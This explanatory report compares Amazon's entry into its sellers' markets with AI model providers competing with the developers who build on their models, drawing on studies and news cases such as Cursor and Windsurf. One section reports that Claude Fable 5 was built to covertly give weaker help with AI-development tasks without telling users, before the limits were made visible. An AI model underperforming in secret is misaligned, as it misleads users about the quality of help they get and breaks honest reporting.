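Suppose a seller lists a Japanese garlic press that nobody else offers on the site. Amazon can resell the press by buying it from the manufacturer and offering it on the same product page. This hurts the original seller, but the manufacturer may welcome it. Amazon can also commission its own garlic press and sell it under a private label such as Amazon Basics. The private-label press competes with the manufacturer as well as the seller, and nobody else on the site can offer it.

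Amazon's reselling is much larger than its private-label business, though people often treat the two as one. *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) covers the Home & Kitchen department of Amazon's German site between 2016 and 2021. Products that Amazon sold at some point brought in 39% of the department's revenue, and private labels brought in 0.3%. Private labels are the closer comparison for the lease checker, because a model provider would build its own version and could not resell the start-up's. But reselling provides much more evidence about which products a platform owner chooses to sell.

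### Reselling what independent sellers had found

*Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products on Amazon's American site that only independent sellers offered in June 2013. The products were in electronics, home and garden, toys, and sports. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

That is a risk of about 3.6% a year, compared with the 30% assumed in the earlier valuation of the lease checker. At 3.6%, with the other numbers unchanged, the threat would reduce the value of the business by 21% instead of 60%.

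Amazon preferred products that sold well, had good reviews and higher prices, and were cheap to ship. Holding other characteristics equal, Zhu and Liu found that an average rating above four stars raised the odds that Amazon would enter by 25% compared with having no rating, which would turn a 3% chance into about 3.7%. Each doubling of a product's sales rank, where first place is the bestseller, cut the odds by 10%, so a product ranked 100th was about twice as likely to attract Amazon as one ranked 12,800th. These preferences are fairly mild, though Zhu and Liu point out that Amazon had probably taken the most attractive products before the study began.

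Amazon also tended to avoid products that needed more work from the seller. Zhu and Liu measured this by how often sellers answered shoppers' questions on the product page. Each extra answer a month lowered the odds of entry by about 10%. Amazon may have wanted sellers to keep doing this work, or it may not have wanted to do it itself, and the data don't show which. Either way, the finding fits Teece's argument that an imitator struggles without the service that goes with a product. Amazon was more likely to enter when more sellers offered the product, perhaps because that showed it was easy to obtain.

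To estimate the effect of Amazon's entry, Zhu and Liu paired each product Amazon had entered with one it had seemed equally likely to enter but hadn't. Prices were about the same in both groups. Shoppers paid on average $1.84 less for shipping when Amazon was the seller, and the products Amazon entered had sales ranks 57% lower, which means they sold better. These results are good for shoppers, but the sales ranks include Amazon's own sales, so they are weak evidence of how the original sellers fared.

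By the second check, more than 40% of the original sellers had stopped offering their product where Amazon did not enter, and the share was six percentage points higher where it did. Affected sellers also cut the total number of products they offered on Amazon by about 24% relative to unaffected ones, although Amazon had started competing with only 1.6 of each affected seller's products on average. They also became slightly less likely to pay for Amazon's storage and shipping service.

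The 24% fall is the most worrying result for the survival of small firms, because it suggests that competing with Amazon once discourages a seller from expanding at all. But it rests on two snapshots, and Zhu and Liu matched products rather than sellers, so they can't rule out that the affected sellers were already shrinking. Sellers who listed less on Amazon might also have been moving to eBay. Harvard Business School funded Zhu's work, and neither researcher reports money from Amazon.

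### A larger study with milder results

Crawford and colleagues had a record of every Home & Kitchen sale on Amazon's German site over almost five years. They focused on products that a single independent seller had introduced and that Amazon began selling at least four weeks later, and compared them with products that Amazon didn't sell or hadn't yet begun to sell.

In the 40 weeks after Amazon started selling these products, independent sellers' total revenue from them didn't change detectably. Amazon's own sales were usually worth 3–7% of what the independents had been earning, except on products less than about six months old, where it roughly matched them. About 40% of the time, Amazon had stopped selling the product within 40 weeks. Crawford and colleagues interpret these results as mild market expansion, meaning that Amazon mostly found extra buyers instead of taking its sellers' customers.

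Sellers' profits can fall even when their revenue holds steady. Independent sellers' prices fell by about 3% on average. Suppose a seller buys pans for €15 each and sells 100 a week at €20, making €500 before fees. If the price falls to €19.40 and revenue stays the same, she sells 103 pans but makes about €454, or 9% less.

Amazon supplied the data for this study, paid the researchers for their time and could review the paper for confidential information before approving its release. The researchers say Amazon had no part in the design, analysis or writing. The study required Amazon's records, and the paper reports some results that are awkward for the company, but Amazon had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

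The two studies may also differ for reasons other than funding. Zhu and Liu followed the particular seller whose offer Amazon displayed by default, while Crawford and colleagues added up all the independent sellers of a product. If the weekly revenue of the seller who discovered a product falls from €1,000 to €600 and newcomers pick up the other €400, the total doesn't change, even though she has lost 40% of her sales. Crawford and colleagues also gave more weight to products with more revenue, whereas Zhu and Liu counted every product equally, so slow-selling products had more influence on their result. The studies also cover different countries and years.

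The only outcome both studies measured in some form was whether sellers left, and their results on it are closer than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Liu found about six extra departures for every 100 original sellers. Crawford and colleagues found about seven fewer active sellers for every 100 products when Amazon entered products that had been on sale for around two years or more. For the newest products, they found more sellers after Amazon entered, but they warn that Amazon and the other sellers were probably responding to the same surge in demand.

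Their results on new products are harder to interpret. Sellers who had already introduced at least two fast-growing products launched far fewer new ones after Amazon first entered one of their markets. Among sellers with at least one such product, launches generally fell by 40% to 80% after Amazon or a large independent seller entered. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean. A seller with two hits has probably been lucky as well as skilful, so she is likely to do worse over the next few years whatever Amazon does.

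Crawford and colleagues support this by showing that entry by the 100 largest independent sellers was followed by similar or bigger falls. That makes it unlikely that Amazon did something uniquely harmful, but it doesn't show that entry is harmless, because competition from any large, efficient rival could discourage a small seller. Only 1% of sellers were hit this way two or more times, but they brought in 8% of the revenue in this analysis, and they should be the most affected if the theory of copying is right. Whether Amazon's entry reduces innovation remains an open question, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, and they say they don't dismiss the accounts of individual merchants whom Amazon displaced.

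In Germany, Amazon favoured fast-growing products with few sellers, as a company looking for bestsellers would. But it was quicker than the largest independent sellers to start selling products with weaker demand and frequent stock shortages, which suggests it was partly filling gaps in what the site offered.

### Amazon's own brands

Crawford and colleagues also looked at 31 of Amazon's best-selling private-label products in the department. For each one, they compared the five highest-earning rivals that appeared beside it on the first page of search results with products in the same subcategory that never appeared there. The rivals' revenue and prices didn't change noticeably after Amazon's version arrived, and Amazon's version earned 1–10% of what those rivals had been earning.

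This evidence is weaker than the reselling results, because the two groups' revenue followed the same trend beforehand only where the rivals were between one and two years old on average. The analysis also leaves out sellers too small to be among the top five, and many new businesses would be in that group.

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States in 2023 and paid them to install a browser extension. The extension hid Amazon's brands for one randomly chosen group, hid random products for a second, and only recorded activity for a third. Participants shopped for items such as batteries, socks and paper towels, with a chance of receiving what they picked. The extension then recorded their browsing for eight weeks.

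People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery. They didn't search for longer or spend more time on other retailers' sites. The only clear difference was that the products they chose had far fewer reviews.

The researchers then used these choices to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to shoppers and what they pay for it. Removing Amazon's brands would lower it by 5.4%, or 17 cents per search. About a tenth of that loss, roughly 2 cents, would come from other sellers raising their prices once a competitor had gone, and the rest from shoppers losing an option that some of them preferred. The loss would be over 10% in some categories and smallest for products such as umbrellas and moisturisers.

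If shoppers switch to other products on Amazon when its brands disappear, those brands are taking sales from the other products. Amazon's brands made up 2.5% of the items in participants' order histories, so even if all those sales went to other products, sales of those products would rise by only about 2.6% overall. Makers of batteries or bin bags would gain more, because Amazon's brands have a larger share of sales there. The low review counts suggest that some of the gains would go to less established products, which could help new sellers.

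The model assumes that other products change only in price. It doesn't account for a founder who never launches a better umbrella because she expects Amazon to copy it, so the 5.4% figure isn't enough to determine whether private labels are good for shoppers in the long run. The researchers' universities funded the study. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the research was finished, and his co-authors say they haven't discussed later changes with him.

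### Who gets the best place on the page

A platform owner can also hurt its sellers without launching anything new, by favoring its own offers. On Amazon, this self-preferencing affects sellers through search rankings, which matter most to someone with her own brand of garlic press, and through the choice of default seller, which matters most to someone selling the same press as others.

Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay found in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* that Amazon's brands ranked higher in search results than other products with similar visible characteristics. The boost was 30–60% as large as the one products get when sellers pay to sponsor them. This shows an advantage over sellers, but it doesn't by itself show that shoppers lose, because they may like Amazon's brands for reasons that price and star ratings don't capture.

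The 2025 study tested that possibility by simulating moving Amazon's brands down, first to the positions that their visible characteristics would justify, and then to the positions that their average appeal to shoppers would justify. Both changes made shoppers slightly worse off, because enough of them wanted Amazon's brands that the harm from moving those brands down outweighed the benefit. The result covers only shoppers, and sellers just below Amazon's brands might still benefit.

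*Self-Preferencing in E-Commerce Marketplaces* (Long and Amaldoss, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that favours its private label in advertising slots. In the model, shoppers lose from the favouritism even though the private label is cheaper than the independent sellers' products, because favouritism also affects which other products they see and what those products cost. Some independent sellers earn more even though shoppers are worse off. The platform doesn't always gain from favouring itself, particularly when advertising raises demand a lot, presumably because sellers will then pay well for the slots.

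The model and the simulation don't directly contradict each other. The simulation estimates how moving Amazon's brands in the search results would have affected a particular group of shoppers in 2023, while the model shows what can happen when a platform favours itself in advertising. The simulation is better evidence about Amazon, but the model is a reason not to assume that shoppers on every platform would fare the same way.

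When a shopper clicks "Buy Now" on Amazon, the order goes to the default seller. Amazon calls this part of the page the Buy Box, and by one industry estimate it accounts for 80% of Amazon's sales. For *Steering in One Click*, Raval (2022) collected about 3.5 million offers for more than 800,000 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, and worked out how Amazon's system weighed each offer's price against who was selling and shipping it.

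His statistical model scores each offer. A rise of one unit in the logarithm of the price lowers the score by 8.371. Being an independent seller who uses Amazon's warehouses lowers it by 1.239 compared with being Amazon, even for a seller with a million ratings and a perfect record. The price increase that would do the same damage is:

e^(1.239/8.371) − 1 = 0.16, or 16%

If Amazon and this ideal seller both charge $20, the system treats her offer as if it cost about $23.20, so she would have to charge about $17.25 to be treated the same as Amazon. If she ships the goods herself, the deduction is 3.147, equivalent to a 46% higher price, and she would have to charge about $13.70.

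Some of the 46% may reflect slower delivery, which Raval couldn't measure. The 16% is harder to explain that way, because Amazon ships both offers. Part of each figure comes from products where Amazon leaves the box empty when no offer is good enough. Without those products, the 16% falls to 10% and the 46% to 31%. The figures for books are far above average, while car accessories show no clear preference for Amazon over sellers who use its warehouses. Raval did the work in his own time and notes that it doesn't represent the views of the Federal Trade Commission.

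A seller that loses the box can lose most of its sales. Raval cites a Wall Street Journal report about a seller of Pillow Pets, a soft toy, whose sales fell by nearly 80% after Amazon began offering the same toy at the same price. But outside books, music and films, the typical product had only one offer, so for most products Amazon could not favor its own offer over another seller's.

Raval's simulations suggest that Amazon's preference for its own warehouses matters more than its preference for itself as a seller. If the system treated ideal sellers who use the warehouses as Amazon's equals, Amazon would lose the Buy Box on only about 0.5% of products. If it also treated those who ship their own goods as equals, Amazon would lose the box on about 7%, and the average price in the box would fall by 0.6%. Both simulations assume that sellers don't change their prices or how they ship. Sellers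 may therefore bear much of the cost of self-preferencing through the fees they pay Amazon to store and ship their goods so that they can stay in the box. A model provider could do something similar by giving faster service to developers who also buy its hosting.

### Did Amazon use its sellers' data?

The strongest accusation against Amazon is that it used sellers' confidential sales figures to decide what to sell. In 2020 the U.S. House antitrust subcommittee reported repeated complaints that Amazon used this information to find popular products, which it then copied or bought directly from the manufacturer. Since 2014, Amazon's policy has forbidden its retail staff from using an individual seller's private data to compete with that seller. Crawford and colleagues mention many claims that Amazon enforced this policy inconsistently in the United States and India, but they knew of no violations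 on the German site.

The policy allows Amazon to use figures that combine several sellers. That protects a seller when 20 others offer the same pan, but if she is the only one selling it, the combined figure is her own. Crawford and colleagues found that products with only one seller made up 6–8% of revenue in their analysis of Amazon's choices. They couldn't test whether Amazon used individual sellers' data.

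The European Commission, which came closest to a ruling, opened a case in July 2019 and sent Amazon its formal objections in November 2020. According to the Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the decision that closed the case, its preliminary view was that Amazon dominated marketplace services in Germany and France and had broken competition law by using sellers' non-public data in its own retail business. The Commission had examined the data available to Amazon's automated systems as well as to its staff.

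Amazon disagreed but offered to change its practices, and in December 2022 the European Commission made those promises binding. They bar Amazon from using marketplace sellers' data, according to the Commission's announcement, *Antitrust* (2022). Such a decision doesn't establish that a company broke the law (IEU Monitoring, 2022). But if Amazon breaks its promises, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove the original case (EUbusiness).

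The Commission investigated the accusation for more than three years and still had concerns at the end, but it never made a final finding. Zhu and Liu's evidence doesn't prove the accusation. They think Amazon's choices followed the marketplace too closely to be a coincidence, and they cite interviews in which current and former executives said Amazon used the marketplace to learn what to sell. But they also note that Amazon's buyers could have learned a great deal from the site's public sales ranks and reviews. A model provider's rivals have no such public ranking, so its customers' token counts would give it a bigger advantage.

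## What model providers have done in their customers' markets

The evidence on model providers comes from individual cases described by journalists and the companies themselves. It has no comparison groups, most of the companies in it are large, and many commentators have a financial stake in the outcome. The record is longest for coding tools.

### Claude Code and Cursor

Early in 2025, Anthropic showed Cursor, then its largest customer, a preview of Claude Code. According to QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a reposted Forbes article, the two products didn't look like rivals at first. Cursor was an editor where programmers and AI refined code together, while Claude Code was a text window where programmers typed tasks for an AI agent to carry out. Anthropic gave Cursor early access to its models that year and used Cursor's feedback to improve them.

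Better models turned Anthropic and Cursor into rivals. Over the 2025 holidays, Cursor's employees tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found they no longer had to check every line of code it wrote. Someone who can hand over a whole task has much less use for an editor. On January 5, 2026, Cursor held a staff meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model its top priority. In February, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage servicing start-up, cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code.

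Cursor's sales kept growing anyway. Its annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, rose from about $100 million at the start of 2025 to $2 billion in February 2026. Sacra estimates that it reached $4 billion in May. Claude Code had passed Cursor by February, with $2.5 billion, but the market was growing fast enough for both to gain customers. One company's figures aren't enough to tell whether Cursor would have grown faster without the competition.

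The harm is easier to see in Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run the product. The Information reported a margin of −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, so Cursor was spending $123 for every $100 that customers paid. Including the cost of free users, the margin was about −31%, according to *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝, 2026), a Chinese article on why AI apps with many users are still poor businesses.

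Newcomer traced Cursor's losses in 2025 mainly to individual developers whose heavy use of their subscriptions ran up huge bills that Cursor had to pay to Anthropic. Cursor could have set tighter limits, but Anthropic was offering those same developers a better deal. Cursor estimated in 2025 that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing. By early 2026, a person who had seen a later analysis put the figure at about $5,000. If these estimates value the computing at API prices, they overstate what it cost Anthropic, but they would still be a fair guide to what it would cost a company like Cursor to match the offer.

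Claude Code probably wasn't the only cause of the losses, since Cursor was also spending heavily to grow. But *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, a commentary by ethanding that relies on sources close to the company, reports that Cursor made a slight gross profit early on.

Cursor's margin recovered within months and was slightly positive again by April 2026. Sacra credits this to Cursor's own Composer models and to sending more requests to cheaper models. About 20 researchers worked on Composer, and by March one of its models was the second most popular among Cursor's users. Cursor also sold more to businesses, whose plans were profitable and provided about 60% of its revenue by March. It kept hiring throughout, growing from around 150 employees in 2025 to about 400. The lease checker could copy part of this by sending simple leases to a cheap model, but it couldn't afford 20 researchers.

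### Cursor's sale, and OpenAI's threat to leave

In April 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned the model company xAI, agreed to help Cursor train coding models. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), the deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. SpaceX chose to buy, and when the sale closed on August 14, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's huge supply of chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

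Cursor sold to SpaceX for about twice its valuation in the previous funding round, and each of its four founders had a 4.5% stake, worth about $2.7 billion. Few small developers could find a buyer like SpaceX. Even with $4 billion in annualised revenue, Cursor decided it needed a partner with more chips, which supports Casado's view that model companies can outspend the developers who build on them.

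Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its next model, Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days.

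Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell responded that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power to run Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX, and the market research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic's support for Cursor may reflect the value of SpaceX's computing power.

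The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and on December 2 announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections around the use of the models' outputs. These protections matter because SpaceX makes a rival model and could train it on those outputs. A cut-off would also have helped Codex, but OpenAI stayed once it had the protections, which suggests that its stated reason was at least partly the real one.

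SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build the same week. It still offers models from several companies, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that its text-based tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models. So Cursor's users can still choose among models, but a model provider now decides which ones are available.

### Windsurf

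Anthropic gave Windsurf much less warning in June 2025. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said his company lost nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. He had wanted to pay for full capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

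The news roundup *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reported that Windsurf quickly found other companies to run the same Claude 3 models but still couldn't offer the newer Claude 4. Windsurf also restricted its free users. VentureBeat counted the cut-off among the company's most damaging setbacks that spring and summer, when its product became unstable and several partners reportedly backed away.

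OpenAI's $3 billion bid then collapsed. *Windsurf Joins Cognition After Google Hires CEO in $2.4B Deal* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired Mohan. The coding company Cognition bought what was left. Cognition's chief executive said that Windsurf had $82 million in annualised sales and that its revenue from large companies was doubling every quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He had reason to praise a company he had just bought, but the figures don't suggest that sales collapsed. Windsurf's product survived. The company lost its independence, but the takeover talks had begun before Anthropic acted.

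Anthropic's reason for cutting off Windsurf also applies to Cursor, since SpaceX is a direct competitor too. It treated them differently, perhaps because it wanted SpaceX's computing power, so a developer can't easily predict what a provider will do. Both threats followed a purchase, or talk of one, by a rival provider, and neither seems to have been a response to a developer's growth. The lease checker's owner is probably at little risk of being cut off if she doesn't plan to sell it. But if she hopes to sell it to a company that competes with her supplier, rumours of the deal could damage the product before the sale goes through, which makes the business worth less to a buyer.

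### OpenAI, Google and the fight over coding

Anthropic isn't the only provider competing with its customers. OpenAI relaunched Codex in April 2025. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026. Codex's weekly users then rose from about 1 million in March to 4 million in April. Besides its deal for Windsurf's technology, Google launched Gemini Code Assist and Gemini CLI, which *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* lists as rivals to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

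OpenAI has entered other markets too. In June 2025 it added a "record mode" to ChatGPT, which *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI* described as a warning shot to app makers. According to 祝, OpenAI's Deep Research product competes with AI search and research tools, and ChatGPT Sites lets people build and publish apps.

A coding start-up now has at least three suppliers competing with it for customers. But no provider has taken the whole market, because programmers move to a rival when the service gets worse. Asplund describes a repeating cycle in which a company releases the best model, gets more users than its chips can serve, tightens its limits and loses developers to its rival. This happened to Anthropic in spring 2026, when heavy demand for Opus 4.6 slowed the service and developers moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

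### Claude Design and the design companies

Anthropic asked Figma and Canva to be launch partners weeks before it launched Claude Design in 2026. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which relies on reporting by The Information, Anthropic then added so many features just before release that Claude Design competed directly with the partners' products. Figma withdrew. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, left Figma's board, and Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications".

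Canva took part and promotes its presence inside AI assistants as a source of customers. By August, however, its main features were competing directly with Anthropic's own product, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

Nearly all of the almost 85% fall in Figma's share price came before Anthropic launched Claude Design in April, though investors may have expected a product like it. Figma's 41% revenue growth in 2025 also came before the launch, so it doesn't show that the product was harmless. A share price depends on expected profits over many years, so it can drop before any customer leaves. In the earlier valuation of the lease checker, a 30% yearly chance of entry cut the value of the business by 60% while its current profit stayed the same. A fall like that can hurt a company's staff even if its profit hasn't changed,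 because it makes raising money harder and shrinks any pay they get in shares.

Anthropic's entry helped at least one small developer. A founder whom 祝 interviewed had built a tool for automating office tasks. At its peak, it brought in several hundred thousand dollars a month and kept 70–80% of its subscribers. He couldn't raise more money because investors thought a new feature of AI agents would replace such tools. When Anthropic improved Claude's design abilities, he released an open-source design agent to take advantage of the attention this drew. Nearly 50,000 people bookmarked it within a week, and it came to earn more than his earlier product. His success was very recent and could be brief. Apple's launches may have had a similar effect on some independent apps.

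### Law, finance and small businesses

The Information counted 13 Anthropic tools for particular industries, starting with Claude Code in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). In May 2026, Anthropic added agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. Its earlier add-ons for finance and contract review compete with the start-ups Hebbia and Spellbook, according to Asplund. Anthropic used to tell customers before launching something that might compete with them, but no longer always does.

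The law and finance start-ups have mostly replied that their products suit their industries better, meet those industries' rules and offer a choice of models. Harvey's usage gives this some support. Semafor named Harvey as one of the main losers from Anthropic's products, yet also reported that the number of tokens Harvey processes had risen 14-fold in six months. The number of tasks may have grown much less, because AI agents use many more tokens than simple questions do. If the average legal task came to need ten times as many tokens, 14 times the tokens would mean only 40% more tasks. Tokens also cost Harvey money, but its customers are evidently still using it.

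At an investors' event in mid-2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He replied, "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor." He was right about Cursor's sales, but he didn't address its margins or why it needed SpaceX.

Customers well outside the software industry worry about whether they can trust model providers. In July, Anthropic, which sells its models to drug companies such as Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, announced that it would develop drugs itself. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned businesses that they might be giving AI providers valuable data on top of the fees they pay. Rieger points out that Karp and two other prominent critics, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, have interests in Anthropic's competitors. According to Semafor, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they won't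 use customers' information this way, and none of the critics it quotes points to a product that a provider copied from a customer's data.

The customers for Claude for Small Business are small firms such as bakeries and heating repair companies. The people at risk sell AI tools to those firms, a kind of business that AI has made very easy to start. Rieger mentions that a 12-year-old in British Columbia used ChatGPT and Claude to make Voxa, an automated receptionist that answers calls for small businesses. If a provider adds phone answering to its own small-business product, Voxa will have to give customers a better reason to choose it.

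### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Providers can also limit what customers do with a model without cutting off their access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model was designed to give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic said this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it enforced the restriction through the model's safeguards to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

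Researchers who usually disagree about AI safety all objected. Jeremy Howard, who runs the nonprofit Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for anyone else who used it for that purpose. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it had struck the wrong balance.

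Anthropic made the limits visible but didn't remove them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and that API customers receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

In Besanson's model of suppliers that weaken their rivals, the threat of losing fees stops a provider from giving a rival poor service only if the rival can tell that the service is poor. A developer who can see a restriction can take the work to another provider, but hidden limits could remove that protection.

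The limits hardly affect the lease checker, which uses Fable 5 to read leases, not to train models. Some reports said the restriction covers customers who build any AI software, which would include the lease checker, but Goldman's account and Anthropic's 0.03% estimate both suggest it is much narrower. Developers who follow Cursor and Harvey in training their own models have the most to lose, because they may need Fable 5's help to depend less on Anthropic. It isn't clear whether adapting an open-weight model to legal work would trigger the limits.

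According to 龙, Anthropic has weakened Fable on some cybersecurity tasks for its customers, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to accept such limits when its own products use its models. A security start-up could therefore have to compete with a provider that uses a better version of the model the start-up rents, even if the provider's reasons for the limits are sincere.

### Costs and switching, compared with app stores and Amazon

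The studies of Apple, Google and Amazon are useful here only where model providers are in a similar position. One large difference is who sets the independent firm's costs. Apple's commission is a share of what a developer sells, so a free app that gains a million users costs its developer very little extra. Amazon charges its sellers fees, but they buy their goods from someone else. A model provider charges developers for every token, even when their own customers pay nothing.

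Kuse, a founder-funded AI workspace, was gaining over 10,000 users a day in early 2026 when its founder, Wu Xiankun, slowed its growth. Each new user got trial credits worth several dollars. At $3 each, 10,000 new users would cost $30,000 a day before any of them paid. After several price changes, Kuse barely makes a gross profit. 祝 reports that other office assistants have had gross margins as low as −200% while growing.

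The investment firm Bessemer found an average gross margin of about 25% at 20 fast-growing AI companies, compared with about 70% for mature cloud software. A start-up with $1 million in revenue would have $250,000 left to pay its staff at the first rate and $700,000 at the second, enough for three employees or eight if each costs $80,000. So the app-store evidence probably understates the harm to margins and hiring at application developers. Cursor's recovery shows that a low margin needn't be permanent, although Cursor had far more money to spend on the problem than Kuse does.

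Application developers can switch model providers more easily than iPhone developers could leave the App Store, because they can keep every customer when they switch, while leaving the App Store meant losing all iPhone users. Cursor could plausibly have done without OpenAI, since 95% of its traffic already went elsewhere, and Windsurf soon had another source of Claude 3. Cut-offs are therefore less dangerous than the App Store evidence suggests, as long as several providers have good models. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp, warned that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp their customers".

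Older models are easier to replace than the newest ones, as Windsurf's trouble getting Claude 4 showed. This matters most in coding, where customers notice the difference. Switching suppliers also doesn't stop the original provider's own product from competing with the developer's.

### Free products, and features that better models absorb

Apple gave its apps away and built many of them into the phone. Claude Code subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which leaves other companies room to charge less or sell to people who need only a little help. For companies that serve light users, a provider's entry should therefore do less damage than Apple's did. For those that serve heavy users, it may do more, because a subscription can include $5,000 of computing. App developers could match Apple's price of zero because each extra user cost them almost nothing, but a developer who pays for every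 token can't match that subscription for long.

Some large AI companies give their products away. In 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which all make their own models, launched office assistants in China. The free version of Tencent's Workbuddy includes credits worth about 25 yuan a month, which would cost 25 million yuan a month for a million daily users. Traffic to 17 such assistants rose steeply between March and June, but two-thirds of the increase went to the three big companies' products. An investor told 祝 that fewer than ten of the dozens of independent projects he had seen at the start of the year were still going, and that some founders had become sales agents for Workbuddy. This is one investor's impression, and many start-ups in a new market would have failed anyway, but the losses he described are worse than anything the app-store studies found for existing apps.

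Better models can also take over a developer's market without anyone deciding to copy the developer's product. Apple had to build Translate, and Amazon had to find a supplier for each item it resold, so both had reason to leave small markets alone. A general model can serve a small market without such work. In 2023, a Chinese company sold academic papers written by its AI tool for about 70 yuan each, at a cost of 0.1 to 0.2 yuan. It took in about 10 million yuan that year and kept around half as profit. By 2025, the general chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek, whose makers may not have known of the company, could write long texts cheaply or for free. The company's daily revenue from the tool fell from tens of thousands of yuan to a few hundred, and then to nothing.

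The founder of Devv, a search tool for programmers, had a similar experience. He launched it in November 2023 and expected to spend one or two years on search before moving to code generation, but better models ended that stage after about six months. His next product, which built apps from written descriptions, stopped expanding in mid-2025 because it faced competition from both coding agents and general agents. These companies changed direction while their old products were still earning money, so they lost future growth before they lost existing sales.

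The strongest reason to think the older evidence understates the threat is that a better model can copy products at almost no cost per product. Amazon entered only 3% of the products that Zhu and Liu followed over ten months, and Madsen and Vellodi's theory predicts that a platform will leave most products alone because copying each one costs money. When a better model does the copying, being small no longer offers much protection. The heating repair firm is safe because its work is done in person, but the maker of a simple text tool is at risk even if it has few customers.

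Better models also help the developers who remain, but an upgrade that improves the lease checker improves its rivals too, along with the answers property managers get when they paste a lease into a chatbot. Avoiding the kinds of products model companies are building doesn't reliably help either. Kuse spent a long time perfecting a way to read documents on a digital whiteboard, partly because model companies were building chat windows, but Wu eventually concluded that few people wanted to read documents that way.

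### How many markets one company can enter

Apple entered the 22 markets in Leyden's study over about four and a half years, or roughly five a year. Anthropic released its 13 industry tools in about 15 months, or about ten a year. Each covers a much broader area than Apple's sleep tracking or Animoji. Claude for Legal alone could affect contract reviewers, research tools and perhaps the lease checker. Asplund attributes part of this speed to Anthropic's use of its own coding tools. One model can also serve lawyers, bankers and programmers with fairly small changes, while Apple's work on Translate did little to help it build Measure.

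So a founder has fewer nearby markets to move into than the Android developers Zhu and Wen studied, who could shift their effort to safer apps. If she leaves contract review for financial research, she may face competition from the same provider there. The comparison between Apple and Anthropic isn't exact, since Apple's smaller launches could be whole products while some of Anthropic's are add-ons for its existing assistant. A broad product also tends to be shallow, and the law and finance start-ups are counting on that.

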